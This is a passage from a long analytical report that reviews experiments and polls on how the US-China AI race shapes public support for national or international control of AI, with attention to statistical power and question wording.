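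The correlation between the two answers was -0.05 overall and close to zero in every group. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a range from -0.01 among readers of the common-humanity article to -0.12 among readers of the war-risk article. So the war-risk readers were the most inclined to see arming and co-operating as alternatives, but even among them one answer accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the other.

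The experiment can't show whether describing AI as a race changes people's views, because all four groups read the opening about an arms race. Suppose the opening raised support for military investment from 50% to 58%. Every group would then start from 58%, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the increase. Zhang and Dafoe tested whether arguments about how to respond to a race change the views of people who have just read that there is one. Testing the effect of describing AI as a race would require a fifth group who read about the same technology with no mention of China.

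The nationalist article may also have had little effect because many people already thought highly of Chinese AI research, so a warning about falling behind China would not have been news to them. In a separate experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked some people to rate American AI research against that of other industrialised countries, and others to rate Chinese AI research. About 46% rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52% said the same of Chinese research.

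Neither statement was about who should control AI. The mention of common safety standards comes closest to international control, but two governments can agree on standards without creating a body that could enforce them. The survey included questions about which organisations people trusted to manage AI, but these were not part of the experiment. GovAI (2019) called its survey's findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

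### How small an effect an experiment can find

The nationalist article might also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. An experiment's power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

An experiment's statistical power depends on how much its results vary by chance. If two groups of *n* people answer the same question, the gap between their averages will differ from one run to the next. The typical size of that variation, the standard error, is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. With 20 people in each group, it is √0.1, or 0.32 standard deviations.

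With 20 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.32 standard deviations. By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors, which here means 0.62 standard deviations. If the true effect were exactly 0.62, the measured gap would fall short of significance in half of all runs. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84), or about 0.9 standard deviations.

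| People in each group | Effect with an 80% chance of detection (standard deviations) | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 | 10% |
| 250 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.18 | 89% |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | Over 99% |

An effect of 0.2 is a useful benchmark because imagining a war changed people's stated wish for a dominant leader by roughly that much in the 25-country study.

Zhang and Dafoe's groups of 500 were therefore large enough to detect an article's effect if it was as large as the effect of imagining a war. Excluding the roughly 13% of people who answered "don't know" raises the smallest detectable effect only from 0.18 to 0.19 standard deviations. An article with half the effect of imagining a war, 0.1 standard deviations, would have produced a significant result only about a third of the time. The null result for the nationalist article makes a large effect unlikely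 but doesn't rule out a small one.

By the same arithmetic, three informal pilots, with results posted on an internet forum, deserve little more than a mention, though their questions came closer to the issue of control than the 2018 survey's did. In the first, 42 members of an online chat group estimated the chances that the United States and China would co-operate on AI in various ways within the next 100 years. About half of them first imagined being president during a crisis in which China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, Beijing was about to give it control of the armed forces, and advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. Of those who read the scenario, 38% authorised the strike.

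Yet the people who had read about the crisis gave higher chances of co-operation on all four questions. On average, they put the chance that the two countries would move most AI research into a jointly monitored international project at 20%, against 13% for the rest. For an agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons, the averages were 48% and 39%. A test combining the four forecasts gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 25.

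Those are forecasts, and people can forecast things they don't want. Someone who has just imagined a near-war may expect it to frighten governments into a deal, as the Cuban missile crisis did with Washington and Moscow. The small sample also makes the result unreliable, which the p-value doesn't show. With 20 people in each group, a difference on a single question is significant only if it exceeds about 0.62 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.2, any significant estimate will be at least three times too large.

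The two later pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, measured attitudes instead. One used a series of questions to lead participants to consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and the other used the same kind of crisis scenario as the first pilot. Neither significantly changed how much people favoured co-operation. This doesn't contradict the first pilot, since an experiment with groups of 20 would miss an effect of 0.2 nine times out of ten.

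Most participants in the later pilots opposed concentrated control before anyone tried to persuade them. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that no single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI averaged above 6, and trust in any single holder of such power averaged about 2. Preference for a joint international project over a competitive race averaged between 5.6 and 6.1. Averages that high leave little room for a text to raise them. They may also partly reflect the wording, because most people would agree that no single country should have sole control of almost anything important.

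In the crisis pilot, 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike, but the two groups did not differ detectably in their support for co-operation. Though each percentage is based on only a handful of people, the pattern resembles the near-zero correlation in the 2018 survey.

### Personal data as a contribution to the race

*US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025) reports an experiment that compared people who had and hadn't read about the contest. Decoupling is the gradual separation of the two countries' technology industries. The researchers randomly reminded some Chinese internet users of the AI competition between China and the United States, and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They then measured how willing people were to share personal data with private companies, local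 government and the central government.

The main result was that the reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies. The reminders also strengthened the belief that data is key to Chinese companies' competitiveness in AI. Lee and colleagues conclude that reminding people of the conflict can also make them more willing to share data with the government.

That makes sense if people regard their data as a contribution to a national effort. A person who shares data gives up some privacy and gives the country's companies only a tiny advantage, so sharing poses the same free-rider problem as defending a band of foragers. A reminder of the rival may make people more willing to do their share.

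The difference between the reminders matters for the race frame because one presents the two countries as competitors and the other presents China as the target of hostile American policy. Sanctions give people someone to blame, so they should provoke more anger than a report about competition. *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception* (Larsen, 2021), a plan registered before the experiment began, also distinguishes competition from adverse American policies. It called for about 2,400 people, with 250 to 300 in each group.

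Groups of that size could reliably detect effects of about 0.23 to 0.25 standard deviations. But the plan also involved telling some people about privacy violations by private companies, and varying the reminder about the United States within each of the resulting groups. If the researchers pooled those groups, and a third of all participants saw each version of the reminder and a third saw none, each third would have had about 800 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14. Some people had also just read about companies misusing data when they answered, which could make them more wary of companies or more inclined to prefer that the government hold data.

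Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains the effect, because men and people with a college education responded more strongly. This evidence is indirect, because these groups may also know more about AI or be more likely to work for the companies that would benefit, and either could make them respond more to the reminder. Comparisons between subgroups are also less reliable than the main result, because detecting a difference between men's and women's responses takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

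Being willing to give up data differs from accepting central control of AI, which concerns who decides what happens to the most capable systems. A Beijing office worker could let Baidu, the Chinese internet company, have her search history to help it beat Google, and still want Baidu to make its own decisions. The increase in willingness to share data with private companies resembles the American argument that the country should back its firms, and fits poorly with a wish for one authority over them.

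A rise in willingness to share with the central government would be better evidence, especially if willingness to share with local government stayed the same. That pattern would mean people were favouring the centre, whereas a rise for every recipient would suggest general patriotic generosity. Even then, the Chinese state already has far more control over AI companies than Washington does, so the result could show that citizens tolerate an existing arrangement, which is easier than persuading people to create one.

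Survey respondents in China may also be careful about what they tell a stranger about the government. If they were equally careful in every group, random assignment would cancel out the effect. But a reminder of American sanctions could make people feel they ought to sound loyal, which would change their answers even if their willingness to share data stayed the same. A stronger test would ask participants to hand over some real data or set a price on it. The registered plan did include the value people place on their personal data among its main outcomes.

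### Weapons that another country already has

The most direct tests of whether a rival's progress changes people's views have been about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The political scientist Michael Horowitz published an early experiment in 2016. Among people who read no arguments about the weapons, 48% opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Charli Carpenter's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016) on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva.

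In a lecture covered in The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Horowitz said that people were more likely to support autonomous weapons if they learned that other nations were developing them or that the weapons would protect American forces. He added that when the other nations were American adversaries, people's moral qualms "go away". That is probably too strong, since average opposition can fall while many people remain as opposed as before.

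Carpenter, whose own 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, objected that the experiment was biased. Horowitz had given people reasons to like the weapons, such as the protection of soldiers, but no stories of robots malfunctioning or killing civilians. She argued that the way to find out what the public thinks is to ask neutral questions and let people explain their answers. The dispute mattered legally because campaigners for a ban were relying on a clause in the laws of war that refers to the "public conscience".

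Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, replied that he had wanted to learn how arguments change opinion. Some of his participants read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He left out a version in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people initially opposed them. He added that his unprompted results matched hers, although he had used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit).

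The disagreement applies to any experiment on the AI race. Carpenter is right that a one-sided text about Chinese progress doesn't reveal what Americans would want after hearing both sides. Horowitz is right that what citizens hear from others shapes their opinions, and that it is useful to know how far an argument can move them even if nobody hears it alone. Predicting the outcome of a real debate would require giving one group the race argument, another a reply to it, and a third both.

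*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports a newer experiment with 2,500 Americans. It again found that news of other countries' weapons programmes increased support for American ones, whether those countries were allies or rivals. The researchers conclude that concern for security can override people's opposition to weapons they would otherwise regard as taboo.

Fear of an enemy can't fully explain the result for allies, since few Americans fear an attack by Britain. If British work on autonomous weapons makes Americans more willing to build them, people may be reasoning that a respectable country wouldn't do something monstrous, or that the weapons must be useful if others are buying them. They may also dislike their country being behind. On any of these explanations, describing AI as a race could make people more willing to build the weapons without making them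 feel more threatened, and feeling threatened is the first step from the race to support for central control.

DiGiuseppe and colleagues also found that competition from other countries did not affect support for global co-operation to limit AI on the battlefield. This agrees with the 2018 survey, in which the nationalist article did not reduce support for working with China. The two null results count against the prediction, made by several of the theories, that hearing about a rival turns people against international control, though they don't prove that there is no effect.

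A Gallup poll from spring 2025 produced a more striking figure with a weaker method. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that Gallup ran the survey of 3,128 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, almost the same as Horowitz's figures from nine years earlier. When respondents considered other countries building the weapons first, support rose to 53%, and strong support rose by 13 points to 25%.

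The 14-point increase comes from asking the same people a second question, so it isn't an experimental estimate. People who have just said no may take a follow-up about other countries doing it first as a hint that a different answer is reasonable. Gallup also described the competitors as "other nations" and didn't name China, although Axios's headline did. Gallup could have measured how much the rival's name matters by asking one random group about China, another about Britain and a third without naming a country.

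The identity of the enemy may not matter very much. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, in which Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues varied whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This made no significant difference to support for the weapons. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets did influence people, in similar ways in all four countries. However, every participant read about an enemy of some kind, so the experiment doesn't test whether having an enemy matters.

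Surveys without an experiment can't establish what causes people's views. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) were surprised to find that people in nine countries who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some people may want a dangerous technology because they expect adversaries to have it, and they call for direct tests of that idea.

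Support for AI weapons is only loosely connected to support for central control of AI. People who want the weapons want a government programme, because armies belong to governments, but the government may simply buy what it needs from private companies. Axios reports that the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. These contracts paid the companies without putting them under government management. Control did become an issue in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled publicly over restrictions the company wanted to place on military uses of its systems. An experiment could describe that quarrel to participants, mention a Chinese rival to only some of them, and ask which side should have the final say. The answers would measure support for national government control much more directly than a question about killer robots.

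### The China argument against AI rules

Abiri shows that in American politics the race with China serves mainly as an argument for lighter regulation. Researchers could easily test this argument by showing it to a random half of participants and then asking everyone whether they support the same AI rules. Nobody seems to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026, although campaigns and lobbyists may well have run some privately. This is a large gap because lighter regulation is the most common use of the race frame, and because the test would measure support for national government control, one of the outcomes the other experiments miss.

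The closest published evidence comes from polls and message research. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter AI rules even if that meant giving up the lead to China. Republicans opposed regulation more than Democrats and independents did.

This kind of forced choice shows that regulation still wins when people weigh it against the China argument, but it can't show how much the argument reduces support. Suppose 70% of voters favour stricter rules when nobody mentions China and 56% favour them in the forced choice. Stricter rules would still have a majority, but the argument would have reduced support by a fifth. If the first figure were 57%, the argument would have had almost no effect. Researchers could distinguish these cases only by comparing the responses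 with those of people who answered a version without China.

In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), conservative participants worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some of the conservative men feared that if America regulated itself, nothing would restrain China. Although this is the usual argument against American rules, most of these men favoured a binding international agreement.

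Their reasoning is consistent, because a rule that applies only to Americans gives China an advantage that a rule for both countries doesn't. A message about the race could therefore lower support for national control of AI while raising support for international control. This finding comes from a few men in message research, so it is a hypothesis to test in an experiment. It does suggest that a researcher who asked only about American rules might record someone as opposing control when that person wants more of it internationally.

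Some participants in the same research expected the government to enforce AI rules incompetently, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Such doubts could cancel out whatever demand for control a threat creates, so it would be worth measuring trust in the proposed authority before people read about the race.

An experiment designed for this question would use at least four texts about the same AI technology. Two would mention a race with China and two would not. One text in each pair would also include an argument for lighter rules, such as the claim that regulation slows innovation. Everyone would then answer separate questions about a dominant leader, checks on the president, national control of AI and international control of AI. Comparing answers from readers of the two texts without the argument would show the effect of the race frame alone. The experiment would also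 show whether the argument for lighter rules persuades more people when it comes with the race.

These experiments need many participants to detect small shifts in opinion. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly divided, an experiment needs roughly 800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 7 percentage points, and 4,400 for a shift of 3 points. The invented chain of reactions described earlier added about 12 supporters of central control per 1,000 readers, and detecting that effect would take about 27,000 people in each group. Comparing political parties would require still more. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI, so the same text might move the two parties by different amounts, and a researcher would need enough people from each to detect the difference.

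## American surveys on rivalry with China and who should run AI

The experiments on the AI race mostly did not ask who should be in charge of AI. One American survey asked people both that and how they felt about China leading the world in AI. The survey had no random assignment, so it shows only which views are correlated.

### What the survey asked

In March and April 2025, 2,000 adults answered a survey through the American Life Panel, a standing group of survey-takers run by the research institute RAND. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives the results on rivalry, and *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) adds the results on control.

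People gave three ratings from 0 to 10:

- How important it is that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use. 72% gave a score of 6 or more, and 37% gave 10.
- How concerned they would be if China were the world leader. Again 72% gave 6 or more, and 38% gave 10.
- How important it is that a responsible body, such as the US government or a non-profit, monitor and oversee AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. 78% gave 6 or more, and 48% gave 10.

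Wanting America to lead and fearing a Chinese lead overlap only in part, although the figure for each was 72. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.56, so one accounts for about 31% of the variation in the other.

The survey also asked who people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who chose one of the other six options, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

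Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people who chose it may have had a strong one. Someone who has never thought about the question and someone who thinks nobody should have such systems would tick the same box. Some people do hold the second view. In the small pilots on superintelligent AI described earlier, trust in any single holder of such AI averaged about 2 out of 7.

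The wording also limits what the answers show. Sargent and colleagues interpret them as views on oversight, but operating a system differs from regulating it. Someone could trust Google to run its models and still want the federal government to license them. "Multinational partnership" is also vague, since one person may picture a body of governments and another a group of companies from several countries.

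### Concern about China and the choice of who runs AI

The researchers used a multinomial logit, a method for predicting which of several answers a person will choose. It compares each answer with a baseline, here "none of the above", and estimates how the odds of choosing that answer instead of the baseline change with each characteristic of the person, holding the others constant. The characteristics were the three ratings plus sex, generation and household income.

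For concern about Chinese leadership, the coefficient was 0.135 for the US government, 0.108 for private firms and -0.046 for a multinational partnership. These numbers are logarithms of odds ratios. To convert one, raise *e* (about 2.718) to that power. An extra point of concern therefore multiplies the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by *e*^0.135, or 1.14. Ten points, the whole length of the scale, multiply them by *e*^1.35, or about 3.9. The same steps for all three ratings give these odds ratios:

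| Choice, compared with "none of the above" | Concern about Chinese leadership, 0 to 10 | Importance of US leadership, 0 to 10 | Importance of monitoring, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 3.9 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Private firms | 2.9 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Public-private partnership | 1.6 (not significant) | 12.2 | 1.3 (not significant) |
| Multinational partnership | 0.6 (not significant) | 5.1 | 8.0 |

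The table leaves out a foreign government and "no oversight necessary", neither of which had a reliable link with concern about China.

To turn these odds ratios into percentages, take a woman from Generation X (born between 1965 and 1979) whose household income is between $50,000 and $100,000, and who gives 8 out of 10 both to American leadership and to monitoring. The published coefficients imply these chances for her answer:

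| Her answer | If her concern about China is 0 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | 52% | 30% |
| None of the above | 25% | 22% |
| Public-private partnership | 15% | 22% |
| US government | 5% | 17% |
| Private firms | 3% | 9% |

Her chance of choosing the US government rises about three and a half times, but at the highest level of concern she is still more likely to choose a multinational partnership. These are the model's estimates for one kind of person. A 25-year-old woman on a low income with the same ratings would be about twice as likely to answer "none of the above" if she had no concern about China.

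So concern about China goes with wanting AI in American hands, public or private, which is different from wanting central control. Preferring Google to a multinational partnership is a move away from central control, while preferring the US government only changes who holds that control. For the woman in the example, the combined chance of choosing the US government or a multinational partnership falls from 57% to 47% as her concern rises. This fall depends on the -0.046 estimate for multinational partnerships, which could be due to chance. If the true figure is zero, the combined chance falls only from 57% to 55%.

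Subtracting one coefficient from the other compares the government directly with private firms. For concern about China, the difference is 0.135 minus 0.108, or 0.027, an odds ratio of only 1.3 over the whole scale. Sargent and colleagues don't test this difference, but it is probably too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the link with private firms is also weak. It passed a 5% test, but the model contains 60 coefficients besides the intercepts, and about three would pass that test even if none of the characteristics mattered.

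How much people value monitoring predicts whether they prefer the government or private firms far better than worry about China does. The coefficient is 0.111 for the US government and -0.097 for private firms, a difference of 0.208. The odds of choosing the government over private firms are therefore eight times as high for someone at the top of the monitoring scale as for someone at the bottom. The coefficient for a multinational partnership is 0.208, higher than the government's. Unlike worry about China, valuing monitoring predicts support for central control in this survey, whether national or international.

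The researchers also write that valuing monitoring went with more support for multinational governance even among people who see AI as a national competition. Their model doesn't test that, because it adjusts for concern about China but estimates a single effect of valuing monitoring for everyone. They would have had to estimate the effect separately for those who most see AI as a competition.

The ratings of American leadership are the hardest to interpret, because high ratings were associated with every substantive answer, including a foreign government and no oversight. Sargent and colleagues take this to mean that people who care about American leadership are more willing to state any preference. That seems right, and is a reason not to read much into the large odds ratios in the middle column.

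### What else concern about China may stand for

The model adjusts for age, sex and income but not for political party, which is a serious omission. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries such as China highly important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to co-ordinate AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

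Party alone could therefore produce the pattern, even if worrying about China had no effect on whether people want AI in American hands. Suppose 500 Republicans and 500 Democrats take a survey, and 350 of the Republicans and 200 of the Democrats worry about China. Suppose also that 40% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats want AI in American hands, whether they worry about China or not. Of the 550 worried people, 170 (31%) would want AI in American hands, compared with 105 (23%) of the other 450.

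General outlook is another possible explanation. RAND found that people who knew more about AI applications rated American leadership as more important, after adjusting for sex, education and age, but were neither more nor less worried about a Chinese lead. It concludes that the worry reflects feelings about China as a whole, not about AI. If so, a person with a high score may just dislike foreign influence and would give the same answers about ports or vaccines. Telling her more about the AI race might not change her answers.

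Age is less of a problem because the model includes it, though only as four broad generations. Influence could also run the other way, since people who already think Americans should run the most important technologies have a reason to fear a Chinese lead.

Another problem is that people rated American and Chinese leadership before they chose who should run AI, so everyone had the rivalry in mind. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment had the same flaw, since all its groups read about an arms race. The question order does make it more striking that most people who picked a substantive option still chose partnerships over the US government, because they had just been thinking about a Chinese lead. We don't know whether that preference would have been stronger without the reminder.

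### Why 72% and 43% can both be right

A year later, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important that the United States be the world's leader in developing AI. The gap between this figure and RAND's 72% does not necessarily mean that support fell, because the two surveys used different scales.

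Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists five possible answers: "extremely important" (22%), "very important" (21%), "somewhat important" (34%), "not too important" (13%) and "not at all important" (9%). Pew's 43% includes only the top two. RAND's 72% includes everyone who chose 6 to 10 on an 11-point scale, even those barely above the middle. Many of those people would presumably have told Pew that American leadership was "somewhat important", and adding that answer raises Pew's total to 77%.

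In RAND's survey, 72% of respondents gave 6 or more, 56% gave 8 or more, and 44% gave 9 or 10, which is almost the same as Pew's figure. The result depends heavily on the cut-off, and no cut-off is the correct one. The surveys also used different panels 14 months apart, and RAND asked about the development "and use" of AI, so even a careful conversion of the answers couldn't show whether opinion had moved.

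Pew's other question is more useful because it measures whether Americans think they are behind. Pew found that 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project in which only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in ten years.

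Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership, by 54% to 34%, even though fewer of them thought China was ahead (30%, compared with 43% of Democrats). The figures differ even more by age, from 56% among people aged 65 and over to 26% among those under 30. Wanting to lead looks more like patriotism or a view of America's place in the world than a response to feeling behind.

### Polls that set speed against safety

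AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults in September 2026 that asked how important several goals for government policy were. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and as many said so of protecting workers. Slightly under half said so of competing with China. Respondents could call every goal important because they did not have to choose between them.

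Several other polls asked people to choose. Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 what the top priority of American AI policy should be. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a similar choice in June 2026, after mentioning the argument for staying ahead of foreign competitors. Gallup offered a choice in 2025 without mentioning rivals.

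| Poll | Option for speed | Option for care | Speed | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Advance rapidly to keep a lead over China and other nations | Develop AI carefully to deal with risks inside the United States | 19% | 80% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Add no review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly | Have the government review advanced models before release | 19% | 69% |
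| Gallup, 2025 | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | Keep rules on safety and data security, even if development is slower | 9% | 80% |

Respondents clearly preferred careful development to speed in all three surveys, but none of the surveys told them that care might mean losing to China. Fox News mentioned China only to say that speed would prevent a Chinese lead, so a voter could choose careful development while assuming that America would stay ahead anyway.

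The two polls whose questions did include the trade-off had different results. In the Change Research poll of April 2026, described earlier, more people wanted stricter rules than opposed them, even among Republicans. A Politico poll five months later found less support for caution. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritise staying ahead. The wording may explain the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds like a burden on companies, while "slow down" sounds like the country losing its lead.

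An undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, comes closest to testing the China argument. At first, 19% wanted policies that allowed rapid AI development and 66% wanted policies that limited it. After the same people had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% wanted rapid development and 50% wanted limits. The 14-point rise in support for rapid development is as large as the shift Gallup found on AI weapons, and it has the same weakness, because both polls asked the same people twice. It is probably an upper limit on how far the argument can move opinion in one sitting.

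Rivalry can also be an argument for control. When the AI Policy Institute asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, and 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the institute's question about safety review, foreign competition was the reason given for leaving companies alone, and 19% chose that option. In both questions the public preferred the option that restrained companies, whether rivalry was presented as a reason for restraint or against it.

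An earlier survey question from the same institute mixed the two arguments. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by a group that campaigns for regulation, gives the July 2024 wording. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option included a promise to stop the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so it also appealed to fear of enemies.

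### Which authority Americans would accept

In December 2025, Fox News asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. The tech industry got 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while another 11% said nobody should regulate it. The president, the option closest to rule by a dominant leader, therefore tied for last with no regulation. Since many Americans already think China is ahead, this counts against the idea that a public anxious about China wants one strong person in charge. However, the question didn't mention China, and some people may have answered with Trump in mind. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, and that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

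Support for a federal role is much broader. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 62% preferred safety standards that the federal government sets and checks, and 24% preferred standards that companies set and check themselves. The size of such majorities depends on the wording. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared eight versions of the question and found support for oversight between 59% and 78%. Support was lowest for government testing for national-security risks, in a question that included the objection that testing could give Washington too much influence and slow American development.

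People who want a federal role do not necessarily want Washington to have sole authority. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 52% wanted the federal government, not the states, to lead on AI. But in the AI Policy Institute poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress passes a law, and another 20% would let them set their own rules. Centralising power to stop state regulation, as Trump's 2025 order tried to do, therefore has much less support than federal safety standards.

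A CBS News poll of 2,051 adults in September 2026, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that people wanted companies and the government to manage AI together. They also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and they wanted development to slow down. The last two views conflict only if America slows down alone, because it could keep its lead if China slowed too.

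That would take an agreement, and Americans are divided about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that 51% of voters wanted to co-ordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently, a gap within the 3-point margin of error. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, 55% were in favour and 26% against, even though the question included the objection that China would go on developing AI without restrictions. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% against. However, the question's argument for shared standards mentioned co-ordinating with allies, so many supporters may have pictured an agreement with countries such as Britain and Japan rather than China.

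In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. Such distrust can lead people either to reject a treaty or to want inspectors. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives some evidence for the second reaction. The programme, based at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, which is close to the two-sided test that Carpenter wanted for opinion on autonomous weapons. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against a treaty banning those weapons convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. After hearing both sides, 74% still favoured the treaty, with an international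 agency to enforce it. Support was nearly equal among Republicans (75%) and Democrats (77%).

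## Surveys across countries on who should govern AI

RAND linked concern about a Chinese lead in AI to a wish to keep AI under American control, but everyone in its survey lived in one of the two competing countries. If the competition shapes what people want, Germans and Brazilians should give different answers from Americans and Chinese people. Testing this requires asking the same questions in many countries.

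In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States on who should govern AI. Ehret (2022, *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*) had already compared five countries, but asked 932 people which of two algorithms to prohibit rather than who should make the rules.

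### Aim, authority and level

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposals whose features a computer had picked at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- Its aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
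- Either each country would set its own rules or many countries would agree on them together.

Each person judged nine pairs, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. A short text before each set described what AI might improve and what worried people about it. The questionnaire's only reference to rivalry between countries was a mention of arms races in the warfare text.

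People chose about 56% of the proposals aimed at safety and 44% of those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 points. They preferred government to firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3 points each.

Those gaps are smaller than they would be in a direct comparison. In three pairs out of seven, both proposals had the same aim, so the choice couldn't show which aim people preferred, and including these pairs pulls the averages towards 50%. When the aims differed, people picked safety over innovation an estimated 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they picked international rules over national ones only about 53% of the time.

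The preference for government over firms also depended on how far people had got in the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg put the three topics in random order, and the preference was 4 points stronger in the second set of pairs, and 3 points stronger in the third, than in the first. Since the overall gap was only 3 points, the gap in the first set must have been about half a point, an almost even split. Thinking through several cases may have persuaded people that firms shouldn't write their own rules. This preference for government is much weaker than the one the AI Policy Institute found when it asked Americans whether the federal government or the companies should set and check safety standards.

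Results differ greatly between countries, which the pooled figures do not show. The numbers in the table are in percentage points, and a positive number means that people preferred the option named first.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | -2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3 (not significant) | 10.5 | -4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
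| India | 3.0 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | -3.0 (not significant) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (not significant) |

People in four countries preferred government to firms, and people in five preferred international rules to national ones. Only Chinese respondents clearly wanted both government authority and national rules, the combination closest to control by one's own government. Their preference for national rules was slight, and they would have picked a national proposal over an international one a little over 53% of the time.

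Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, but they preferred rules that promote safety to rules that promote innovation. Their least popular combination was national rules that promote innovation and are developed by technology firms, which Lundgren and Tallberg consider closest to current American policy. Their estimates imply that Americans would choose such a proposal 40% of the time, compared with 60% for international safety rules developed by governments.

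The online panels included few people with little education, so the researchers gave their answers extra weight, up to 17 times the average in India. This makes the estimates for India, South Africa and the United Kingdom less precise than those for the other countries, and limits how finely the countries can be compared. The American figure on international rules is clearly lower than the German, Brazilian, Indian and South African ones, but its difference from the British figure is borderline and could be due to chance. About 39% of all respondents failed an attention check, but excluding them hardly changed the results.

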